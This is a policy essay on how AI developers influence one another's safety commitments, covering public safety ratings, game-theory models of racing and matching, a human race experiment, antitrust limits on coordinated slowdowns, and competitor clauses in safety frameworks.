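City AM reports that Anthropic's rivals had signed broader agreements with the Pentagon. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models, and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. xAI committed to military work "without ideological constraints". The institute's reviewers pointed to employee dissent over military contracts at Google DeepMind, and to complaints of retaliation there.

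The reversals look like a race to the bottom. Once one capable developer accepts a buyer's terms, the buyer loses less by walking away from a developer that refuses, so refusing hurts that developer more and achieves less. The order of events doesn't prove that this happened, because executives may also have come to believe that democracies need AI for defence. According to the institute, Anthropic was also among the first to seek national-security work. If rivals pay more attention to surprising decisions, as companies did with same-sex benefits, a cautious developer's move into military work may have made it easier for others to follow.

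The limits Anthropic defended were also narrow. In June 2026 an interviewer asked Amodei whether the US military had used Claude in a strike on a school in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he didn't know, but that such a use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

### How a public grade creates pressure

Campaigners and rating bodies can put indirect pressure on a developer by influencing people who could turn down its jobs or cancel its contracts. The political economist David Baron calls this private politics, meaning attempts to change a company's conduct without going through government. In *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (2007), Baron and Daniel Diermeier describe a campaign as a demand, a reward if the company meets it and a threat of harm if the company refuses. For example, campaigners might ask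 a furniture chain to stop buying timber from ancient forests, promise to praise it if it agrees and threaten a boycott if it doesn't.

A public rating works in a similar way. The questions on the score sheet serve as demands, with a good grade as the reward for meeting them and a bad grade as the threat. Rating bodies grade rivals side by side, so a company also has to worry about scoring lower than its competitors.

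A low grade does a company little harm unless journalists report it and recruits, customers, investors or legislators then treat the company differently, or the company fears that they will. A company that cares about its grade can raise it by changing what it does, publishing what it already does, or finding the answers that earn points with the least effort.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

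The Transparency Index measures what companies disclose, not how safe they are. University researchers score companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point, such as whether a company says how much computing power it used to train a model, or which outsiders assessed the model's risks before release. Two researchers score each indicator separately and settle any disagreement, then the company can contest the result.

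| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public material |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports by the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | Reports by seven companies; public material for the other six |

The rise in 2024 is good evidence that scoring can change what companies disclose. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition six months earlier, but this time the researchers asked companies to write reports addressing each indicator. Wan and colleagues report that companies published new information on 16.6 indicators on average, and that every company that appeared in both editions disclosed something new. Because the companies wrote these reports for the index, they probably would not have released all of this information without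 it.

In 2025, after seeing their draft scores, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on about 19 indicators each, and their final scores rose by almost 10 points on average. Some also described for the first time how they protect their model weights.

Some of these points were easy to earn. In 2024 several companies gained points by clarifying that they didn't use human labour to create training data. The original scoring rules also rewarded vague answers, such as a broad description of what a model could do, even if customers learned nothing useful from them. The researchers tightened such rules for 2025.

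Those changes make the fall from 58 to 40.69 hard to interpret. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. The researchers also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI, which got 14 points.

New companies can't account for the whole fall, because many of the old ones also scored lower:

| Company | Change from 2024 to 2025 | Wrote a report for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
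| Amazon | −2 | Yes |
| Anthropic | −5 | No |
| Google | −6 | Yes |
| OpenAI | −14 | Yes |
| Meta | −29 | Yes |
| Mistral | −37 | No |

Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, but the fall in their number from fourteen to seven doesn't explain the pattern in the table either. Anthropic stopped writing a report and lost only 5 points, while Meta wrote one and lost 29.

Tougher questions probably explain much of the decline, but some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. A score also doesn't remove companies' reasons for secrecy. Publishing the sources of training data could help copyright holders who are suing, and companies may see their computing resources as a competitive advantage.

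Wan and colleagues think that large companies mainly want to avoid a very low rank. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all finished in the middle, and they would gain little by coming first. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list, while xAI's and Midjourney's scores of 14 show that some companies don't mind coming last. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, concludes that openness depends mainly on each company's priorities, not on industry-wide incentives.

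### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. They graded each company from A to F in each area they reviewed, against fixed standards rather than against the other companies. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area and then averaged the six area grades.

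| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The nine scores average about 1.27, on a scale where a D is 1.0 and a C is 2.0. Of the eight companies in both editions, Meta improved, four got worse and three stayed the same. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the report as a sign that the industry's voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

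The comparison is fairer than the one between the last two Transparency Indexes, because 35 of the 37 indicators carried over. A small change in a grade may still mean very little. The two new indicators cover major safety incidents and military use, so a company could lose marks for conduct that the institute hadn't previously counted. The experts also decided how much weight to give each indicator, and most of their evidence came from the companies.

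Different audiences can make opposite demands of a developer, as with military use. Some reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements" while the Pentagon was excluding the company for placing too many limits on military work. A developer can't satisfy both, and it has more to gain financially from satisfying the customer.

Meta's improvement is the most promising sign that low grades lead companies to improve, but it has other explanations. The reviewers noticed that Meta took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change in leadership. The institute also notes that Meta and four other companies published or updated their safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Meta may also have wanted a better grade, but its improvement alone doesn't show that.

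Companies can also refuse to cooperate. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, compared with five of eight for the previous edition, according to Fortune (2025). For the first time since the index began, xAI didn't answer. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral never replied despite repeated requests, and told a reporter that the index didn't suit its way of developing AI. Mistral publishes models that anyone can download and modify, and customers who choose it for that reason may not care about its grade.

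Ratings may give even a company that wants a good grade the wrong incentive. One reviewer warned of "safety-washing", in which companies advertise their products as safer than the alternatives when they differ only marginally on the largest risks. Anthropic ranked first with a C+ overall and a D+ for existential safety. If recruits and customers look only at the ranking, the top-ranked developer has little reason to improve until a rival catches up.

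Ratings can have more influence when legislators draw on them. Wan and colleagues report that the first Transparency Index informed the EU AI Act's transparency rules for general-purpose models and a bill in the US Congress. A company that ignores a low score may later have to disclose the same information to a regulator.

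## When matching a rival's safety commitment pays

Matching a rival's safety commitment can affect a developer's reputation with recruits, customers and rating bodies. But safeguards take time and money, and rivals that don't adopt them may gain ground. Whether matching benefits the developer therefore depends partly on what other developers do.

### Two games that differ by one number

Suppose developers A and B are each deciding whether to give outside testers a month with every new model before release. The table shows their payoffs (A's first in each cell) if this is a prisoner's dilemma like the earlier one about safety tests.

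| | B adopts | B holds out |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A holds out** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

B earns more by holding out whatever A does, so A's example makes no difference to B's best choice, however sincere it is.

Now suppose being the only developer without outside tests becomes embarrassing, which lowers the payoff for holding out alone from 4 to 2. The other payoffs stay the same.

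| | B adopts | B holds out |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A holds out** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, though any of them could catch a hare alone. If A adopts the commitment, B now earns 3 by matching and only 2 by holding out, so it matches. If A holds out, B does too. Both outcomes are stable, and A can decide which one they reach by moving first.

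B also has to believe A. Suppose B thinks there is a probability *q* that A will carry out the tests. B then expects 3*q* from adopting and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = *q* + 1 from holding out, so it should adopt only if *q* is at least one half. A public commitment raises *q*, but by less if B suspects that A will quietly skip the tests or later drop the promise, as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

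Safeguards that require little of a developer and are visible to outsiders are more likely to produce a stag hunt, because the embarrassment of holding out can easily exceed the burden of adopting them. Slowing down the training of new models requires much more, so it is more likely to produce a prisoner's dilemma. This could be why OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators within a day, while no executive who endorsed Amodei's essay agreed to a particular rate of progress.

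### A threshold model with five developers

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter applied similar reasoning to crowds. In his best-known example, each of 100 people in a square will join a riot once a certain number of others have. One person will start alone, another needs one rioter to join, another needs two, and so on up to 99, so everyone ends up rioting. But if the person who needs one rioter needed two instead, the riot would stop at one person, even though the crowd is almost identical.

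The same idea works for AI developers. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. There are *N* developers, and *m* of a given developer's rivals have already adopted a safeguard. The developer adopts it too if

*r* + *pm* ≥ *c* + *d*(*N* − 1 − *m*), where

- *r* is its own gain in reputation from adopting
- *p* is the embarrassment of holding out, for each rival that has adopted
- *c* is the cost of the safeguard
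- *d* is the ground it loses to each rival that hasn't adopted.

Solving for *m* gives the developer's adoption threshold:

*m* ≥ (*c* + *d*(*N* − 1) − *r*) / (*p* + *d*).

Each new adopter increases the embarrassment of holding out by *p* and removes a rival that would have gained ground, a benefit worth *d*. The two games above are special cases with two developers, *d* = 0 and a cost that exceeds *r* by 1. They differ only in *p*, which is 0 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the stag hunt.

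In this example, five developers each have *c* = 4, *d* = 1 and *p* = 2, but their reputational gains are 8, 5, 2, −1 and −4. A gain can be negative if a developer's customers or supporters dislike the safeguard. The table gives each developer's threshold in this case and after two separate changes.

| Developer | *r* | Threshold | Threshold if B's *r* falls to 2 | Threshold if *c* rises to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
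| A | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| D | −1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| E | −4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| **Number that adopt** | | **5** | **1** | **0** |

In the original case, A adopts alone. B then gains 5 + 2 = 7 from adopting and loses 4 + 3 = 7, which is just enough for B to adopt. C, D and E follow in turn, even though D and E would each have lost reputation by going first.

If B's reputational gain falls to 2, B will adopt only after two other developers have, and only A has. C also needs two, so adoption stops with A. An observer might conclude that four of the five developers don't care about safety, even though only B's gain has changed from the case in which all five adopted.

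B and C could still solve the problem by adopting together. Each would then see two adopters (A and the other), which is enough, and D and E would follow. An agreement between two developers would raise the number of adopters from one to five.

When the cost rises to 7, even an agreement among all five wouldn't last. E would need five adopting rivals but have only four, so it would want to leave. D would then need four but have only three, and so on until nobody was left. Developers in this position need something that changes the costs and benefits, such as a penalty for leaving.

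People outside the companies can change the result by changing these quantities. In the case where only A adopts, if an evaluator cut the cost of the safeguard from 4 to 1, B's threshold would fall to 1 and all five would adopt. A campaign could have the same effect by raising the embarrassment per adopter from 2 to 5.

Nobody has measured these quantities for real developers. The model also counts every adopter equally, whereas the history of same-sex benefits suggests that a reluctant company's decision to adopt influences others more than a willing company's does. It assumes, too, that developers can see whether their rivals have adopted.

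### Danger and hidden progress

The degree of danger from AI can also change which game developers are playing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, slower than full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

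The possible outcomes depend on λ, roughly the rate at which a race would cause a disaster. "Pacing" here means both firms keep in step with safety research.

| Danger | What can last |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| λ between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only |

When the danger is low, each firm earns more from a race than from joint pacing, so neither wants to slow down. When the danger is in the middle range, the situation resembles a stag hunt, in which both firms would earn more if both paced but might end up racing. If an event such as the Hugging Face attack convinces executives that the danger is greater than they thought, they could move from the first row to the second, where a rival's restraint may be worth matching.

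However, a firm in the middle range can't end a race just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *g* is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the danger, 0.9, falls between them. Against a rival that always races, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3448 per unit of current profit by racing, but only 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing again. In the simpler stag hunt, B could treat A's decision as final. Here either firm can speed up again at any time, so slowing down doesn't commit a firm to staying slow.

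Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between the time a firm develops a model and the time its rival sees it. During this delay, a firm can race while appearing to pace. Putting a constant danger of 0.9 into their formula gives each firm a payoff of 0.400 from joint pacing. A firm that cheats gets only 0.345 if its rival notices at once and starts racing too, but almost 0.417 if the rival takes very long to notice. Cheating gives the higher payoff once the delay exceeds about 0.61 time units in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which don't correspond to any particular number of months.

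Embedded evaluators who tracked a firm's internal progress could shorten the delay and make pacing possible in more cases. They couldn't guarantee pacing, because two firms that expect each other to race will still do so if there is any delay at all. When the danger is low, no amount of openness makes pacing worthwhile for the firms.

Rivals may also respond to restraint by slowing down only partly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. In the main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on how much computing power they devote to research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If only one lab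 follows the rule, its rivals slow down somewhat, but the risk falls much less. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every lab.

These figures depend heavily on assumptions, including the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which comes from another group's scenario. The reason for the partial response is more general, since a lab that falls behind still risks losing the prize even if its rival shows restraint. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't remove that risk, because it provides for audits but doesn't limit speed.

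### How people behave in a race

All these models assume that decision makers respond sensibly to their incentives. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, who played in 172 pairs.

Each player ran an imaginary company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more per round, with 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

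The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the proportion of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe each earn 9 + 50 = 59 units. Two who always choose Unsafe each stand to earn 18 + 50 = 68 units but have a 90% chance of losing them, so each expects 6.8. Yet a player who chooses Unsafe just once against an opponent who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize and expects about 99. Players are therefore tempted to choose Unsafe, much as they are tempted to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, though here they could respond to each other from round to round.

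Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and players' general willingness to gamble to predict their choices. Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. The researchers then added the 10% group, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

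They also looked for patterns they hadn't predicted, and found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. For example, if such a player would choose Unsafe 50% of the time after the opponent chose Safe, they would choose it about 65% of the time after the opponent chose Unsafe.

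The effect was weaker in the type of analysis that the researchers had registered in advance. The odds were about 1.3 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%, and the result was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.057). This analysis allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race, which may partly explain why the effect was smaller. The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe choices, is also fragile, because its statistical significance depended on which other factors the analysis included.

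Players had only two options, so those who chose Unsafe more often after an opponent's Unsafe choice also chose Safe more often after a Safe one. If the effect of the opponent's choice is real, a careful first mover might benefit from it, because the other player would be more likely to choose Safe too.

Paid participants are a poor substitute for companies. They could earn a bonus of at most £5 in about 20 minutes, and they had no staff, investors or reputation to worry about. After every round they saw exactly what their opponent had done, while developers often have to guess. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe at almost no risk. An AI developer in second place could still cause a disaster, and the disaster could harm people outside the race. The experiment is modest evidence of how an individual executive might react to a careless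 rival, but much weaker evidence of what a company would decide after its board, lawyers and safety staff had argued about it.

### Promises backed by penalties

The players in this experiment couldn't make promises to each other. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a similar race in which they can. Before the race, two players may each promise to develop safely, and the agreement takes effect only if both join. If one player then breaks the agreement, the other player or an outside institution can slow that player down as punishment. A player that never joined can develop unsafely without penalty.

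Han and colleagues studied a population of 100 players who tend to copy more successful ones. In their main example, unsafe development, or racing, is 1.5 times as fast as safe development. If the chance of a setback is below about 33%, the players race, and racing is better for them as a group. Above about 78%, they develop safely without any agreement. In between, safe development would be better for the group, but without promises or penalties the players tend to race.

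Promises with penalties help most in this middle range. One successful type of player promises to be safe, keeps the promise if the other player has made it too, and punishes players who break it. If the other player refuses to promise, this player races, so a rival can't exploit its restraint by refusing to join.

The penalty has to slow the cheat much more than it slows the punisher. The agreement worked well when punishing reduced the cheat's speed by 1 and the punisher's by only 0.3. When it reduced both speeds by 1, some players survived by promising to be safe and then cheating.

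Real developers have no direct way to slow a rival down. Han and colleagues suggest instead damaging the public reputation of a developer that breaks its promise, which is easy but may be too weak a penalty. xAI, for example, kept Grok 4 on the market while rivals' researchers criticised the company for publishing no safety report. Developers could impose a heavier penalty by jointly refusing to share research or computing power with a company that broke its promise, but this could break antitrust law.

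### Matching a rival and agreeing with one

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer that reads a rival's announcement and independently decides to do the same has made no agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a lawsuit claiming companies made an agreement must allege more than similar behavior.

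If A announces that it will delay its next model by six weeks, and B announces a similar delay after its board discusses the news, B's decision is normally lawful. If the two chief executives had settled on six weeks by phone the day before A's announcement, B's decision would be part of an agreement, even with nothing in writing. Courts can infer an agreement from private contacts, or from a sacrifice that would have made no sense unless the rival had promised to make it too.

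Developers with a high adoption threshold face a particular difficulty because they make a sacrifice only if others do. They would be wise to keep records showing that they were responding to rivals' public announcements. Offering to slow down if rivals do the same carries some legal risk even if nobody accepts. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, because its chief executive had used a public call with analysts to invite its only major rival to end a price war. An offer to delay a product for safety reasons is different, but it is also a proposal that competitors compete less.

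Some agreements between rivals are lawful, depending largely on what they cover. Exchanging details of a cyberattack does little to restrict competition. An agreement to slow down development is legally riskier. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could see it as a restriction on output or innovation, and that existing protections for joint research cover it only partly.

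A good motive may not protect an agreement between developers to delay a release from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Developers might distinguish their case by showing that the delay gave them time to make a better product, but relying on that argument would be risky.

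Uncertainty about antitrust law can discourage cooperation that would turn out to be lawful. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter developers from testing models together, sharing incident reports or pausing when a model crosses a danger threshold. Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on this in 2024. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025.

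### The 2026 proposals for an exemption

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would exempt some cooperation between AI companies from antitrust law. Banks's office presented it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage, and Google supports it (*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, 2026). Schiff's office names Bob Latta and George Whitesides as the bill's leading supporters in the House (*Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager*, 2026).

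The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information about threats and agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI. They would have to do so solely to reduce the security risks the Act lists, such as AI that escapes human oversight or improves itself in dangerous ways. Developers B and C in the threshold example could use this provision to adopt a delay together.

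The companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated delay. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall. The notices would be confidential, so other developers would feel pressure to match an agreed delay only if the companies announced it.

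The companies disagree about whether they need an antitrust waiver. Amodei has called for a narrow one, but lawmakers, regulators and some smaller firms worry that it would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

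Current and former antitrust officials are also sceptical of an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect leading companies from competition. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, invited developers with concerns to come and discuss them.

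Part of this disagreement comes from treating different kinds of cooperation as one. Woodward pointed to 2014 guidance that allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats, but Mondaq notes that it doesn't necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. So Lehane could be right that OpenAI's current talks need no exemption, even if an agreed slowdown would be legally risky. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for such a slowdown.

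Companies can already ask the Justice Department to review a planned collaboration in advance. But Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, object that official opinions take months and are therefore too slow in an emergency. Tim Schnabel leads an institute that publicly supports the Banks–Schiff bill.

The bill's prospects were poor in the autumn. On 15 September, Claims Journal called the chances of any AI proposal passing by the end of 2026 slim. Two days later, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, still asked its contributors whether an agreed slowdown was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection. Without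 an exemption or clearer guidance, a developer that wants its rivals to slow down takes the least legal risk if it slows down alone, says so publicly and leaves them to decide for themselves.

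## How the loosening of a commitment spreads

When a developer leaves its rivals free to decide whether to adopt its safety commitment, they may decline. The developer must then choose whether to keep the commitment itself. If it gives the commitment up, that decision can influence others as the original promise did, and rivals can copy it just as easily. Customers can also encourage developers to loosen their commitments, as the Defense Department did when it pressed for fewer limits on military use.

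The threshold model with five developers also works in reverse, and a retreat by the first mover can do far more damage than a retreat by the last follower. Suppose all five have adopted the safeguard, and A drops it because it no longer thinks the safeguard worthwhile. E sees three other adopters instead of the four it needs, so it leaves. That leaves D with two instead of three, then C with one instead of two, and finally B with none instead of one, so they leave as well. If E had dropped out instead of A, the other four would have stayed, because none of them needed E.

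### Clauses that tie safeguards to a rival's

Some developers' safety frameworks include a competitor clause, which lets the developer relax its safeguards if a rival has released a comparable model with weaker ones. METR's original 2023 proposal allowed for something similar. Anthropic's first framework allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the clause to cover any rival that passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

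Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that six developers' frameworks referred to rivals' models in this way, some only by implication. The researchers work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London. Three of the clauses, in their most developed forms, work as follows:

| Developer | When it may relax its safeguards | Conditions it sets itself |
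|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| OpenAI, since April 2025 | A rival releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards | Confirm this rigorously, announce the change, avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk and stay more careful than the rival |
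| Google DeepMind, April 2026 version | Similarly capable public models have few safeguards | None specific to rivals, whose models are one factor among several |

Anthropic justified its clause by saying that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly states that in such a case "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", but its clause was still a large change. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival had already done so.

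The clauses themselves may have spread by imitation, but the evidence that other developers copied Anthropic is weak. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs within four months of Anthropic's broader version, and OpenAI followed two months later. But the Paris deadline explains most of the February dates, and Anthropic and the others could all have drawn on METR's proposal.

### What an honest comparison requires

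Absolute risk is the total danger from AI. Marginal risk is how much one model changes that danger compared with a baseline, such as the tools people had in 2023 or the developer's own previous model. Williams and colleagues think it is generally sensible to look at marginal risk, and they see the appeal of using a rival's model as the baseline. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a nerve agent, a strict filter on a second model costs money and annoys honest chemists but doesn't stop a terrorist, who can use the first. However, they find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept lower safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

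To use a competitor clause honestly, a developer would need to establish three things.

1. The rival's model has really passed the danger threshold. Developers struggle to establish this even for their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025 without knowing whether it needed them. For a rival's model, a developer may have to rely on public test results that are incomplete or exaggerated.
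2. The rival's safeguards are really weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and two different techniques can give equal protection.
3. Relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't add meaningfully to the total risk.

Whether an unsafe model adds to the danger already posed by a rival's model depends on the kind of danger. For weapons, it adds nothing only if malicious users know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt the first two conditions and think the third unlikely, because two models with different strengths may together enable something that neither could alone. Accidents, such as harmful medical advice, increase with the number of people using unsafe models. The risk of losing control of AI also grows with each unsafe model. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that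 at least one does is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%.

Comparing models one at a time can also hide a danger that several models share. Under Meta's first framework, a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. If two developers release equally dangerous models, either model alone would be enough for the catastrophe, so neither would reach the threshold. Williams and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to the case of a worker who gets cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough. Each owner can say that the exposure in its mine made no difference, but courts in some countries would still hold every owner liable.

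### Three developers and a downward drift

Suppose A, B and C each block 99% of dangerous requests. Each has a clause like OpenAI's and interprets it to mean staying 1 percentage point above its least careful rival. But each underestimates its rivals' safeguards by 2 points, because it can't see all of them.

Developer A thinks B and C block 97%, so it lowers its own figure to 98%. B thinks A now blocks 96%, so B lowers its figure to 97%. C thinks B blocks 95%, so C lowers its figure to 96%. Then A reviews its safeguards again.

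| | A blocks | B blocks | C blocks | Requests let through, out of 100 sent to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 99% | 99% | 99% | 3 |
| After one round | 98% | 97% | 96% | 9 |
| After two rounds | 95% | 94% | 93% | 18 |

Each decision lets through at most three extra requests in a hundred, and each developer believes it is still the most careful of the three. Yet after two rounds, the three together let through six times as many dangerous requests as at the start. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which increases that each look acceptable add up without anyone noticing.

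With perfect information, A, B and C would all have stayed at 99%. The margin in OpenAI's clause stops the drift if developers' errors are no larger than the margin. Anthropic's old clause set no margin, so even a small underestimate could have started a decline.

A margin doesn't help much if one developer deliberately weakens its safeguards. This is the race to the bottom, in which the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest. If C cuts its figure to 80% to save money, A and B may drop to 81% even if they judge C's figure perfectly. The three then let through 58 requests instead of 3, although only C wanted lower safeguards.

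A fixed baseline would prevent both problems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, like the company's main framework, measures one level of biological and chemical danger against the tools available in 2021, so rivals' new releases can't change the baseline. By contrast, the lowest tier in DeepSeek's policy depends on what other companies release.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

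Anthropic gave up its most demanding promise by rewriting its policy, without first using the competitor clause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Readers understood this to mean that the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind, although the competitor clause, in a footnote, made the promise conditional.

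On 24 February 2026, in the week its dispute with the Defense Department came to a head, Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3. Anthropic (2026) said that tests were unclear, governments were slow, and no company could meet the highest requirements alone. As an example of the last problem, it cited RAND, an American research institute that ranks defences against the theft of model weights from Security Level 1 to 5. RAND considers level 5, meant to stop the most capable states, currently impossible.

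The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its April version, sets them side by side:

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its existing filters, access controls and security | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
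| AI helps expert teams make far deadlier weapons | Extend existing protections to more uses and advise governments on early detection | Protect against well-resourced attackers, probably at about RAND's level 4 |
| AI replaces the company's researchers or doubles the pace of AI progress | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and test models' alignment | Make a strong case that neither leading states, insiders nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe |

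Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals that the company promises to grade itself on publicly. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. If Anthropic goes ahead despite a high level of risk across the industry, partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must explain its comparison with those rivals. If that reasoning plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent oversight body, must approve the report.

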